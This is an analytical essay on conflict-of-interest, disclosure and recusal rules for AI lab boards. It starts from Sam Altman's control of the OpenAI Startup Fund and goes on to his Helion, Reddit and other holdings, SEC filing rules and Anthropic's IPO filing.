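# Conflict-of-interest rules for AI lab boards after the OpenAI Startup Fund

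## The OpenAI Startup Fund and what counts as a conflict of interest

The OpenAI Startup Fund is a venture capital fund, launched in 2021, that invests in young companies building AI products. Although the fund carries OpenAI's name, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, legally owned it until March 2024. OpenAI's directors learned this in 2023, the year they dismissed him. The discovery helped bring about a new conflict-of-interest policy at OpenAI in 2024, and critics still cite the discovery when they ask for stricter rules at AI labs.

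A person has a conflict of interest when they must make a decision for an organisation and another interest could sway that decision, whether or not it does. A purchasing manager whose sister owns one of the bidding firms has a conflict before any bid arrives, and still has it if the contract goes to the best bidder. Saying that someone has a conflict means that the organisation should not rely on their judgement alone in that decision, not necessarily that they have done anything wrong.

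Whether an outside interest conflicts with a director's duty depends on what the director is supposed to serve. OpenAI's directors, unusually, owed their duty to a mission. OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit corporation meant to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at most valuable work, benefits everyone. It later added a for-profit arm to raise money. In a filing in its litigation with co-founder Elon Musk, OpenAI (2025) described that arm as bound to pursue the nonprofit's mission and subject to the control of the nonprofit's board. Investors could earn returns up to a cap, and anything above the cap went to the nonprofit. Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, quote OpenAI's description of the nonprofit's principal beneficiary as "humanity, not OpenAI investors". A director's outside interest was therefore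 a conflict if it could work against the mission, rather than against the shareholders as in an ordinary company, and many commercial interests in AI could do so.

The board had six members in November 2023, according to Fortune (2023). Two were Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. The other four were Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University. Those four voted on 16 November to dismiss Altman, and OpenAI announced the next day that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". Nearly 670 of about 700 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. By 22 November Altman was chief executive again, with a new board that kept only D'Angelo from the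 old one.

### The fund from launch to handover

OpenAI announced the fund at $100 million. VentureBeat reported at launch that OpenAI managed it, with money from Microsoft and other partners. Chosen startups would get early access to future OpenAI systems, help from OpenAI's team and credits on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Altman spoke of making large early investments in perhaps ten companies. The fund soon passed that number, with at least 16 investments by The Information's count. By May 2023 investors had committed $175 million, according to Axios' *Sam Altman owns OpenAI's venture capital fund* (2024), and the portfolio included the video editor Descript and the legal tool Harvey. Fan and Nguyen put the gross value of the fund's assets in 2023 at $325 million.

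A venture fund of this type has limited partners, who put in money but do not run the fund, and a general partner, who legally controls it and makes the investments. When a large company sets up a venture arm, it normally supplies the money and owns the arm. OpenAI did neither. Reuters' *OpenAI removes Sam Altman's ownership of its Startup Fund* (2024) reported that OpenAI marketed the fund much like a corporate venture arm, but Altman raised the money from outside limited partners and made the investment decisions. Microsoft was one of those partners. Outside investors are uncommon in corporate funds, as Axios noted, though other companies have taken them. It was more unusual that neither OpenAI nor its nonprofit owned the fund.

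The names of the fund and its general partner did not show who controlled them. OpenAI's 2025 court filing lists the fund as OpenAI Startup Fund I, L.P., and the general partner as OpenAI Startup Fund GP I, L.L.C. Readers had to check securities filings to learn who was in control. Nongaap's *OpenAI Startup Fund* cites the Form ADV, which investment advisers file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), as confirmation that Altman owned and controlled the fund.

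OpenAI's directors learned of Altman's ownership of the fund less directly. The journalist Keach Hagey interviewed dozens of insiders for a book about Altman. In *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI*, Al-Sibai retells Hagey's account. One director heard by chance in the summer of 2023 that something was wrong with where the fund's money went, and the board needed months to establish that Altman was the owner. According to another summary of Hagey's account, *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, directors cared because Altman's ownership meant OpenAI's own investors would see none of the fund's profits. Altman responded that he did not benefit from the fund either.

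Testimony from Musk's lawsuit identifies the director as D'Angelo. According to Rude Vulture's *Open AI CEO Claimed He was Doing It Because He loves it*, a witness said in a deposition that entrepreneurs and investors at a gathering had questioned D'Angelo about possible conflicts in the fund. D'Angelo then wrote to the other directors for clarification, and in the exchange that followed "we learned that Sam was the owner of the fund". Rude Vulture is a minor website and does not name the witness, so the details of the gathering deserve some caution. The account does match Hagey's in outline, since in both a director got the first hint by accident from outsiders.

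The public learned of Altman's ownership of the fund in February 2024, when Axios reported it. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company had wanted to start quickly, that given its structure the easiest course was to "put it in Sam's name", and that it had always meant this to be temporary. The arrangement lasted nearly three years. An SEC filing on 29 March showed that Altman was no longer owner or general partner and that control had moved to Ian Hathaway, a partner at the fund since 2021 who, Quartz reported, had led its investments in Harvey and the language-learning app Speak. OpenAI repeated that the original set-up was temporary and added that it had involved "no personal investment or financial interest from Sam".

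In May 2024 Toner gave the first detailed public account of the dismissal by a director who had voted for it. In *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation*, an episode of the podcast The TED AI Show, Toner said that Altman had kept several things from the board or described them inaccurately. One was his ownership of the Startup Fund. According to Toner, Altman had not mentioned it while "constantly" claiming to be an independent director with no financial interest in the company.

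Altman gave a fuller explanation in court two years later, on 12 May 2026 (Bloomberg, *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*, 2026). Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial live for The Verge, reported that Altman said he never received any money from the fund. He said he had held the general partner's position for a time "as the only person on the executive team without OpenAI equity", and that there would have been adverse tax consequences if any of the others had held it.

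This is compatible with what OpenAI said in 2024, since "our structure" could easily refer to a tax problem. But it explains only why the company chose Altman over another executive, not why the owner had to be an executive when a company or the nonprofit could in principle have held the position, or why the transfer to someone like Hathaway had to wait until 2024. Lopatto and Field don't report Altman naming any tax rule. OpenAI's tax lawyers may have a good answer to these questions.

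### Ownership, control and financial interest

Much of the argument about the fund goes wrong because "Altman owned it" can mean three different things.

Nobody disputes that Altman was the fund's legal owner, meaning that his name was on the documents. According to Reuters, he also controlled it, meaning that he had the power to make its decisions, such as which startups got money and on what terms. In most venture funds, the person with ownership and control also has a financial interest, meaning that they make money if the fund does well, because the general partner customarily keeps around a fifth of the profits. OpenAI's position is that Altman owned and controlled the fund but had no financial interest in it.

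The sums are large enough to matter. If the fund's assets were worth $325 million against $175 million committed, the paper gain was about $150 million, and the general partner's customary 20% share would be about $30 million. This is only a rough illustration, since the fund's terms are not public and paper gains often disappear. But someone is normally entitled to that share, and OpenAI did not identify who was in its statements.

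The evidence that Altman had no financial interest in the OpenAI Startup Fund is OpenAI's word and his own, but both gave it in circumstances where a lie would have been dangerous. *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show*, a long post that checks Toner's claims one at a time, points out that the SEC was investigating OpenAI when the company said he had "no financial interest", and that internal documents would probably confirm or refute this. Altman's 2026 statement that he "never received any money" was court testimony, but it is a weaker claim. Venture funds tend to pay out late, so a general partner can go years without receiving any money and still hold a valuable right to future profits. OpenAI's statement rules out such a right, so it would have to be false for Altman to have had a money motive in the fund itself.

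### Control without profit

Suppose, then, that OpenAI's account is accurate in every particular. Could Altman still have had a conflict?

Fan and Nguyen think so. They call his double role, as chief executive of OpenAI and controller of the fund, the most troubling part of the arrangement, because it let one person influence both how OpenAI developed its technology and which startups got money to deploy it. They worry in particular that Microsoft and the other outside investors could press for fast deployment in fields such as health care and law at the expense of safety. They give no example of this happening, and the safety argument is rather speculative. The argument about influence is stronger, as a hypothetical case shows.

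Suppose a competitor of Harvey asks OpenAI for the same early access to a new model that Harvey already has. OpenAI might do well to agree, since it would gain a second customer and the public would gain a choice of legal tools. The fund's limited partners would prefer that it refuse, because their money is in Harvey. Altman answers to OpenAI's board for that decision as chief executive, but as the fund's general partner he is also supposed to increase the value of the limited partners' investment. The two roles can conflict even if he owns no shares in Harvey.

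Influence is also valuable to the person who has it, even when it pays nothing directly. Founders and investors remember who backed them, and Altman had uses for that goodwill. Mathews (2023), in *Sam Altman quietly got $75M from the University of Michigan*, reported that he was raising a separate fund for his own venture firm, Hydrazine Capital, in the same year. He also had a large personal portfolio, including more than $2 billion in companies that had done business with OpenAI, according to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies that dealt* (2026). None of this proves that the Startup Fund helped his other investments, but it makes it hard to treat control of the fund as a burden he carried for the company's convenience, with no value to him.

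Axios asked whether Altman could have kept the fund if he had stayed dismissed, and whether any contract would have prevented it. OpenAI did not answer the second question. If no such contract existed, the board could take away Altman's job but not his control of a $175 million fund with OpenAI's name on it. Legal ownership alone, without any share of the profits, would have given him bargaining power that a chief executive should not have over the directors who supervise him.

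The reply is that Altman gained nothing. He took no money, and the fund existed to get promising companies to build on OpenAI's models, which OpenAI wanted anyway. The Information likewise described the strategy as a way to tie a generation of startups to OpenAI's models and Microsoft's cloud. It is common for a chief executive to also run the company's venture arm, and hardly anyone calls it a conflict.

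The comparison fails in one respect, though, because OpenAI had no money in this fund. In an ordinary venture arm, the company owns the investments, so if its chief executive gives a portfolio company a generous deal, the company bears the cost but also receives any eventual gain. OpenAI would have borne the cost of such a deal while the direct profit went to outsiders. Their interests probably aligned most of the time, but they could conflict over price, access, or a portfolio company's rival that OpenAI ought to have served.

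That is enough for a conflict under the definition above, which does not require that Altman gained anything personally. The conflict was milder than if he had been taking a fifth of the profits, since personal gain is the motive people most reasonably fear, and no public evidence shows that the conflict swayed any decision. But if OpenAI's account is right, a disclosure form that covered only executives' *financial* interests would have missed it, because Altman could truthfully have answered "none".

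### What the board did not know

Toner complained instead that Altman had not told the directors about the arrangement, and that complaint does not depend on whether it was a conflict. A board that knows about a conflict can approve it, perhaps with conditions. If an executive does not disclose an arrangement that turns out to be harmless, the directors still have a grievance, because it was their job to decide whether it was harmless.

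OpenAI's public replies mostly address the conflict of interest. Altman's lack of a financial interest and the temporary nature of the arrangement are reasons to think it did little damage, but neither justifies leaving the board uninformed. *Sam Altman's reputation gets dragged further into the mud* (Meyer, 2024) reports that, after the podcast, OpenAI pointed to the law firm WilmerHale's review for the new board. The review had concluded that the old board did not act out of concern about product safety, OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors. But in its summary of the review, OpenAI attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust between Altman and the directors. An undisclosed fund is the sort of thing that damages trust, so the review's findings and Toner's account can both be true. Altman said that he "very significantly" disagreed with Toner's recollection of events, but did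 not address the fund specifically.

Toner's claim that Altman did not tell the board about the ownership is strong, because it fits both accounts of how the directors found out. Her claim that he kept saying he had no financial interest in OpenAI is weaker. *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview* looked for public statements to that effect and found none. The nearest was his remark to a Senate committee that he had no equity in the company. This was true of direct holdings, but he had a small indirect stake through a fund of Y Combinator, the startup accelerator he once ran. Toner may have meant private statements to the board, which only the people present could confirm or deny.

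The fund was only part of the reason for the dismissal, though Al-Sibai comes close to treating it as the whole reason. In a deposition that jurors watched in May 2026, Toner attributed the decision to a "pattern of behavior" involving honesty and candour rather than to any single act (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). She testified that directors were used to being poorly informed and had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. The fund probably mattered more because it was easy to check than because of the money involved. Directors can argue for a long time over whether a chief executive was candid about safety procedures, but they can check the records to see whose name is on a fund, and Altman could have told them in one line of an email in 2021.

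## Disclosure of outside interests to the board, regulators and the public

A working disclosure rule would have required that email. Disclosure is the least restrictive conflict-of-interest rule, since an executive who discloses an interest can keep it and stay in every meeting. But directors can fully comply with a badly drafted rule and still tell colleagues almost nothing about their interests.

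### What a disclosure rule has to settle

A disclosure rule must specify who reports, which interests count, how large they must be, how often people update their reports, and who reads them. For example, the US Internal Revenue Service's sample policy for charities requires directors, principal officers and members of committees with board powers to report a financial interest in any organisation with which the charity has a deal or is negotiating one. Interests held through a business or a family member count too, and there is no minimum size. They also sign a statement each year that they have read the policy and will follow it.

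That policy has two gaps that matter at an AI lab. It covers only financial interests, and OpenAI said Altman had none in the Startup Fund, so the policy would not have covered his control of it. The yearly statement is also only a promise to comply and doesn't list holdings, so the board learns of an interest only if its owner recognises the conflict and discloses it.

The US government is stricter with its own senior officials. Each year they must disclose assets worth more than $1,000 and most debts above $10,000, including those of spouses and dependent children. They must also report share trades within 45 days, and the public can read the reports. Debts are included because owing money can influence someone as much as owning shares. If an executive borrows against shares in startups and the shares lose value, the lender can ask for more collateral or repayment. This gives the executive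 a reason beyond profit to keep those startups' valuations up.

Who receives a disclosure matters as much as what it lists. A board needs the most detail because it can act on a particular deal, by keeping the interested person out of it or getting a second opinion on the price. A regulator needs enough to check that the organisation followed the law. Members of the public, including investors and employees, can't intervene in a deal, but they sometimes know things that directors don't, as D'Angelo found when outsiders raised the Startup Fund with him. Telling one audience does not inform the others. A securities filing named the fund's owner, but OpenAI's directors still needed to be told directly.

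### The holdings of Altman and Brockman

Altman had far more to disclose than the OpenAI Startup Fund. In *The Opaque Investment Empire Making OpenAI's Sam Altman Rich* (2024), the Wall Street Journal's Berber Jin, Tom Dotan and Keach Hagey reported that his stakes in more than 400 companies were worth at least $2.8 billion, and that he had a JPMorgan Chase credit line secured on his startup holdings.

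A more precise list came out two years later, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit. The Law Reporters' *Altman Holds Stakes Worth Over $2B in Companies Linked to OpenAI* reports that Musk's lawyer Steven Molo presented a document on Altman's holdings in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI, with values as of 31 December 2025. The largest were $1.7 billion in the fusion company Helion Energy, $633 million in the payments company Stripe and $258 million in Retro Biosciences, which works on ageing. The Star's *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026) lists the others as the chip maker Cerebras, the staff-management software company Lattice, the device maker Humane, Software Applications, the drug developer Trialspark, and Reddit, where Altman had sold his stake by the end of 2025.

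The three largest stakes add up to about $2.6 billion, and Helion makes up nearly two thirds of that. This weakens one practical objection to public disclosure, that a list of 400 startups would be too long to be useful. The public list could be limited to companies that deal with the lab, and at the end of 2025 it would have fitted on half a page. The board would still need the full list, because any of the other companies could become a supplier or customer at any time.

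Greg Brockman testified that his stake in OpenAI was worth nearly $30 billion and that he had put none of his own money into the company (AP, 2026). That stake could conflict with a mission that is supposed to come before profit, even though it is not an outside interest. The trial also showed that Brockman holds stakes in two startups that Altman backed and a percentage of Altman's family fund, as the House Oversight Committee (2026) noted in a letter to Altman.

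I expect most disclosure forms would miss the family fund, since it need not do any business with OpenAI. A board should still know about it. A chief executive's senior colleagues are among the few people who can notice when his private interests are affecting a decision, and Brockman's own wealth depends partly on how well Altman's investments do.

Most of these details became public through a lawsuit by a hostile co-founder who runs a competitor. No rule required OpenAI, Altman or Brockman to publish them.

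### OpenAI's review and its 2024 policy

OpenAI's new board had dealt with the matter in private. On 8 December 2023 a special committee of directors hired WilmerHale to review Altman's dismissal. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, according to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024. WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its powers but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also concluded that the old board's public statement about Altman's lack of candour had accurately recounted the decision and the reasons for it.

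The summary does not mention the Startup Fund or any of Altman's investments. OpenAI released only a few paragraphs, so outsiders cannot tell whether WilmerHale examined the fund or the investments closely.

Along with the summary, OpenAI announced new corporate governance guidelines, a stronger conflict-of-interest policy, an anonymous whistleblower hotline for employees and contractors, and additional board committees. The announcement gave no details of the conflict policy, such as who reports, what counts as an interest, or what happens after a report. The board also set up an audit committee whose task, in the Wall Street Journal's words, was "to review potential conflicts involving directors and officers", including Altman. *Oversight chair seeks information from OpenAI's Sam Altman about potential financial conflicts* (Wieder, Los Angeles Times, May 2026) reported that OpenAI had never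 disclosed the committee's findings.

In *OpenAI Quietly Scrapped a Promise to Disclose Key Documents to the Public* (2024), WIRED's Paresh Dave reported that OpenAI had for years told tax authorities that anyone could see its governing documents, financial statements and conflict-of-interest rules. When WIRED asked for them after Altman's dismissal, OpenAI said its policy had changed and provided only a limited financial statement.

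There are decent reasons to keep individual reports private, since they contain family finances and the names of companies in unannounced talks. But OpenAI could publish the policy itself without revealing anybody's holdings, and readers could then check whether it covers control, loans and family funds.

The hotline might have made up for some of this, but only if employees were willing to use it. According to reporting cited by the House Oversight Committee, some OpenAI staff avoided an internal chat channel about a possible investment in Helion because they feared their words would end up in court. An anonymous hotline is meant for people in that position, but whether any of them used it is not public.

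### The 2026 letters from Congress and the states

James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Altman on 8 May 2026, during the trial. He asked for a briefing from a senior OpenAI lawyer or other officer on how the company identifies and prevents conflicts. He also asked for every document about the audit committee and all conflict policies for directors and officers since 2015. The deadline was 22 May.

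Comer said he was concerned that executives might use a nonprofit's money to inflate the value of companies they hold stakes in, and that the results could inform legislation on conflicts and audits. His request for old policies is more useful, because the committee could use them to see what Altman had to report in 2021, when the Startup Fund began, and whether he broke a rule or OpenAI lacked one. But Comer asked for the documents on the committee's behalf, so even a complete answer might not reach the public.

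Four days later, ten Republican state attorneys general wrote to the SEC, which reviews the documents of companies that plan to sell shares to the public. Austin Knudsen of Montana led the group, which included the attorneys general of West Virginia, Alabama, Arkansas, Florida, Idaho, Iowa, Louisiana, Nebraska and Oklahoma (West Virginia Attorney General, *Attorney General McCuskey, coalition of AGs urge SEC to review OpenAI*). They wanted OpenAI's conflicts of interest, material relationships and transactions with executives made public (Bloomberg Law, *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI's Public Offering*, 2026). OpenAI did not immediately respond to press questions about either letter.

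The attorneys general argued that state pension funds would be "forced buyers" of OpenAI shares, because many funds hold whatever is in a market index. This is a good reason to worry about Altman's conflicts, but it weakens the case for relying on disclosure, which mainly protects investors who can decline to buy. In their letter, they also asked for more than disclosure, writing that the SEC "must not permit that apparent misconduct to persist if OpenAI goes public". The SEC has little power to prevent that. It can require a company to describe its chief executive's conflicts fully and punish it for leaving them out, but it does not judge whether the company is well run.

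### What OpenAI would have to publish before selling shares

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public files a registration statement, Form S-1, with the SEC. Under Item 404 of the SEC's Regulation S-K, the company must describe any deal above $120,000 in which it took part and a "related person" had a direct or indirect material interest. Related persons are directors, executive officers, holders of more than 5% of the shares, and their immediate families. The description includes the person's name, the nature of the interest and the sums involved. For a first sale of shares, the company must disclose deals from the last three financial years and the current one.

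The company must also describe its policy for reviewing and approving such deals, including the standards it uses and who applies them. OpenAI would therefore have to publicly describe part of the conflict policy that it has kept private since 2024.

Investors would probably learn about only some of Altman's interests, because the rule exempts small stakes. An executive's interest does not count if it comes only from owning part of the other company and all related persons together own less than 10%. Altman's $1.7 billion stake in Helion is probably above that limit, since it is far more than a tenth of what Helion seems to have been worth at the time. His $633 million stake in Stripe is less than 1% of a company worth around $100 billion or more, so OpenAI could leave out its dealings with Stripe. A percentage limit makes sense if the worry is that an executive controls both sides of a deal,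 but less so if the worry is temptation, because $633 million is a great deal of money whatever fraction of Stripe it buys.

The rule handles the Startup Fund better. The exemption for partnerships covers only small limited partners and excludes anyone who is a general partner, so Altman's lack of a profit share would not automatically have excused OpenAI from reporting its deals with the fund. The timing of the filing might excuse it, though. If OpenAI publishes its filing in 2027, with 2026 as its last full financial year, the three years covered would start in January 2024 and include Altman's final months as the fund's owner. If it files a year later, those months would be excluded.

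OpenAI said on 8 June 2026 that it had confidentially submitted an S-1 and had not decided on timing (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, Fox Business). Confidential filing lets the SEC's staff comment on a draft before investors see it. The company must make the document public at least 15 days before it starts presenting the shares to investors. In September Altman ruled out a listing in 2026, telling Fortune that it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public" given the concerns about AI safety (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). Until OpenAI sets a date, the SEC may know about its related-party deals while the public does not.

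### Anthropic's filing

Anthropic, OpenAI's closest competitor, already filed publicly for its IPO on 26 October 2026 and listed its shares in November. *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes the offering as a source of enormous fortunes for the company's founders and backers. The filing showed that each of the seven co-founders held about 240 million shares (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*).

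Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) discloses that a founders' company holds a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally, but no right to profits. Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026) reports that the exhibits include two agreements under which the chief executive, Dario Amodei, votes the shares of two charities. Both arrangements give someone voting power without a matching financial interest, and anyone can now read their terms.

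Anthropic's business partners have conflicts too. Amazon and Google sell it computing power and also own shares in it, and the chip company Broadcom has agreed to take up to $42 billion in notes instead of cash for chip rent. Rijo found that Anthropic had blacked out much of the detail, including chip prices and the revenue targets attached to Google's funding. The SEC allows this for terms a company treats as confidential and not material. Readers can see that a shareholder is also a supplier, but they can't tell whether the price was fair. Someone with access to the full contracts, in practice the board, still has to judge that.

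### Does disclosure change behaviour?

Critics of OpenAI have mostly asked for more disclosure to the public. In June 2025, two watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, launched *The OpenAI Files*, an online archive that includes a list of startups in which Altman may have invested and whose business overlaps with OpenAI's. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) urged the SEC to make sure investors understand OpenAI's conflicts and unusual governance before they buy.

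Disclosure leaves the conflict in place. Altman would own just as much of Helion after disclosing his stake. Some psychologists also argue that disclosure can make advice worse.

The best-known evidence on disclosure is an experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, published as *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Student "estimators" guessed the value of coins in a jar that they saw briefly from a distance, and earned more for accurate guesses. "Advisers" examined the jar up close and sent each estimator a suggestion. When the advisers also earned more for accurate guesses, they suggested about $16 on average. When they instead earned more if the estimator guessed high, their average suggestion was about $20 if the estimator did not know about this incentive and about $24 if the estimator did.

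Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice, but not by enough to offset the extra exaggeration, and they earned less than those who knew nothing. The researchers suggested that advisers may exaggerate more after disclosure because they expect a discount and because they feel it is acceptable to mislead someone who has been warned. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), by the same three researchers, found the effect again with house prices.

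The experiments are better evidence against relying on disclosure to small investors than against disclosure to a board. The estimators were students who had no other source of information and could do nothing about the adviser except mistrust him. Small investors are much more like these students than directors are, because directors can hire their own valuer or take the decision away from the conflicted executive.

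Disclosure may affect directors differently, by making it awkward for them to refuse. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people trusted advice less after the adviser disclosed a conflict but felt more pressure to follow it, because refusing would look like an accusation. The pressure eased when they could decide in private. A director is in much the same position when the chief executive discloses in a meeting that he owns part of a proposed supplier. This favours written reports to a committee that meets without the executive. OpenAI's audit committee could roughly fill that role if it meets that way.

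Other evidence favors disclosure. *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) reported that when advisers could choose whether to accept a conflict, those who had to disclose it were more likely to turn it down. If the same is true of executives, the main benefit of disclosure is that it deters them from making investments they would have to explain. The effect is probably stronger when they must disclose to the public than when they disclose to a friendly committee. It would do less about investments they already hold, particularly large, hard-to-sell stakes in private companies like Helion.

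## Recusal, and what to do when it is not enough

When a board learns that its chief executive owns part of a possible supplier, it usually asks him to recuse himself, meaning that he stays out of the decision. This disrupts little, since he keeps his investment and the company can still make the deal if it is a good one. But a deal involves more than one decision. By the time directors vote, someone has proposed the deal and argued for it, and a team has spent weeks on the numbers.

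### The stages of a deal

An executive with a stake in the other company can affect a deal at any of six stages, and a recusal rule can cover most of them.

| Stage | How the executive can affect it | What a rule can require |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | He thinks of the supplier because he owns part of it | Very little, since he can't forget what he knows |
| Proposal | He recommends it to directors or staff | He passes the idea on in writing, states his interest and stops there |
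| Study | His subordinates assess a company they know he owns | The team reports to someone else |
| Negotiation | He can accept a price that suits the other side | He stays out of the talks for both companies |
| Approval | He speaks or votes | He leaves the room |
| Follow-up | He decides whether to enforce, extend or drop the contract | Someone else manages it for as long as he has the stake |

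At the trial of Musk's lawsuit in May 2026, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo asked Altman what his recusal from OpenAI's dealings with Helion, the fusion company, had meant in practice. GeekWire reported that Altman said it covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms". By that account, the recusal applied to deciding whether to go on after a deal had been studied and to approving it, but not to proposing or studying the deal.

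Altman withdrew from some deals more fully than this definition requires. According to Reuters, he testified that he did not sign the 2024 agreement between OpenAI and Helion and was "recused from it on both sides".

Even a rule that covered all six stages would apply to one deal at a time, but a stake also gives its holder an interest in the alternatives to that deal. Altman told the court that "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI goes into securing energy and computing power, which he was already doing while he chaired Helion's board. Suppose he has to decide whether OpenAI should sign a twenty-year contract for gas power. Helion is not a party, so nobody would ask him to step aside, but the more power OpenAI buys elsewhere, the less it needs from Helion. To remove that conflict, the board would have to take all energy work out of his job.

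### Helion in numbers

Altman asked OpenAI's board to explore working with Helion in late 2022 and vouched for the deal. Shivon Zilis, a director until 2023, seems to have described the same proposal at the trial. She said Altman and Brockman had disclosed their interests in Helion and did not vote, according to Local News Matters (2026). But she found the purchase "super out of left field" and a "major bet on a speculative technology". Zilis has four children with Musk, so she is not a neutral witness. If her account is right, Altman and Brockman followed the usual procedure and a director still wondered why the board was considering the deal.

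A later proposal involved far more money. According to Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026), which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting, Altman proposed that OpenAI put roughly $500 million into a planned $1 billion funding round for Helion. The company was behind on its technical commitments and running low on cash. The price valued it at about $35 billion, more than six times its previous valuation.

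Altman confirmed in court that he owned about a third of Helion, a stake worth roughly $1.65 billion in late 2025. At a $35 billion valuation, a third of the company would be worth about $11.7 billion before dilution (the fall in his percentage as new investors receive shares). He would have gained about $10 billion on paper, or $20 for every dollar OpenAI invested. These figures are only an illustration, because he could not have sold such a large stake at that price. His share was also probably a little under a third, since $1.65 billion is 31% of Helion's earlier valuation of $5.4 billion.

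The two companies also had opposing interests on price, since a high valuation was good for Altman as a Helion shareholder but bad for OpenAI as a buyer. At a $35 billion valuation, $500 million buys 1.4% of Helion. In June 2026, Helion (2026) announced that it had raised $465 million at a $15.5 billion valuation, in a round led by the investment firm Thrive Capital. At that valuation, $500 million would have bought 3.2%.

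OpenAI declined to invest, and Helion did not name it among the investors in the June round. One can read this as the rule working. Altman had recused himself from the formal decision, and the people who made it turned down their chief executive on something worth billions to him. The June price suggests they were right, at least about the valuation.

The other answer is that this was an easy case. Most investors would worry about a company that is short of cash, behind schedule and asking for six times its last valuation, whoever proposed the deal. An otherwise acceptable supplier that charges 15% too much would be a harder test of the rule. Although Altman had recused himself, he was still the employees' boss. Some of them were afraid to use the internal channel about the deal, so the people deciding may have heard less criticism than there was.

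Helion also came away with an agreement, which gives OpenAI a separate right to buy up to 50 gigawatts of power from it by 2035. That is more than seven times the capacity of Grand Coulee Dam (6.8 gigawatts, according to GeekWire) and a thousand times what Microsoft agreed to buy from Helion in 2023. During the talks, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that many conditions remained open, including where Helion would produce the energy.

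The contract allows OpenAI to buy but does not require it to, so OpenAI may have given up very little. But Helion has cited the contract in talks with prospective investors, according to Business Today. If Altman neither bought nor sold in the June round, his stake was worth between $4.6 billion and $5 billion afterwards, about three times the late-2025 figure. Nobody can say how much of the increase came from OpenAI's name, since Helion also reported technical progress that year. Still, a board that checks only whether OpenAI is overpaying will miss the conflict when a contract costs OpenAI almost nothing but is valuable to its chief executive.

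The refusal is therefore decent evidence that OpenAI can say no to Altman, but only weak evidence that recusal was the reason, especially since OpenAI has not explained who decided or why.

In March 2026 Altman left Helion's board so that Helion and OpenAI could explore a partnership (Outlook Business' *Sam Altman Steps Down from Helion Energy Board*). This removed one conflict, because a Helion director has a duty to get good terms for Helion. But he kept his shares, so he still had a financial reason to favour the company.

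### Reddit, Stoke Space and SoftBank

OpenAI's board wanted Sam Altman to take part in the Reddit deal despite his conflict of interest. In May 2024, OpenAI agreed to pay for access to Reddit's posts in a deal that GeekWire puts at $200 million. *Sam Altman is set to be one of the biggest winners* (Robison, 2024) reported that Altman had owned 8.7% of Reddit before it listed its shares that spring, making him its third-largest shareholder. Reddit's shares rose 11% in extended trading after the announcement, adding about $75 million to the paper value of his stake, which TechSpot put at around $750 million.

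OpenAI (2024) disclosed Altman's shareholding when it announced the partnership, and said that its chief operating officer had led the deal and its independent board had approved it. Two years later, Altman testified that he had taken part in the negotiations. He said the deal came out of mediation under threat of legal action, and that the board asked him to join because he had the most context. Other people were in the room, and the board kept the final approval. He called this "a well-discussed standard corporate recusal".

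Altman did not recuse himself in the ordinary sense, since he negotiated. The 2024 statement may be literally true, because someone else can lead talks that Altman attends, but few readers would have guessed from it that he was there. The board's reason has some merit, since Altman had been a Reddit director and presumably understood the company well. But an executive will often know the most about the companies he has invested in, so the same reason would excuse him in many of the cases where recusal matters. The board could have asked Altman to brief the negotiators and then leave.

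Altman's talks with the rocket maker Stoke Space never reached a stage that his definition of recusal covers. He approached the company in the summer of 2025 about building data centres in space. Goel describes one proposal in which OpenAI would have invested in steps until it held a controlling stake, possibly spending billions. The Altman family's investment firm, Hydrazine, already owned part of Stoke, which the press did not report until April 2026. The talks ended without a deal. If OpenAI had bought Stoke, Altman could have recused himself from the vote after choosing the company and opening the talks.

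Recusal does not help when a conflict never comes to a vote. According to Oninvest's *Some OpenAI shareholders ponder replacing Altman ahead of IPO*, Altman asked SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, to back Helion too while it was negotiating an investment in OpenAI, and SoftBank joined Helion's 2025 round. OpenAI was not a party to that investment, so it had nothing to approve. But an investor who wants good terms from OpenAI has a reason to please its chief executive, who may later feel indebted to the investor. Only a rule about what executives may ask of OpenAI's investors and suppliers would cover this.

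### What the law requires

OpenAI Group PBC is a Delaware corporation, and Delaware law requires less than most people would expect. Section 144 of the state's corporation law covers transactions between a company and its directors or officers, or between the company and another business in which they have a role or a financial interest. The listed roles include partner and manager, so the section could apply to someone in Altman's position at the Startup Fund even if he had no share of the profits.

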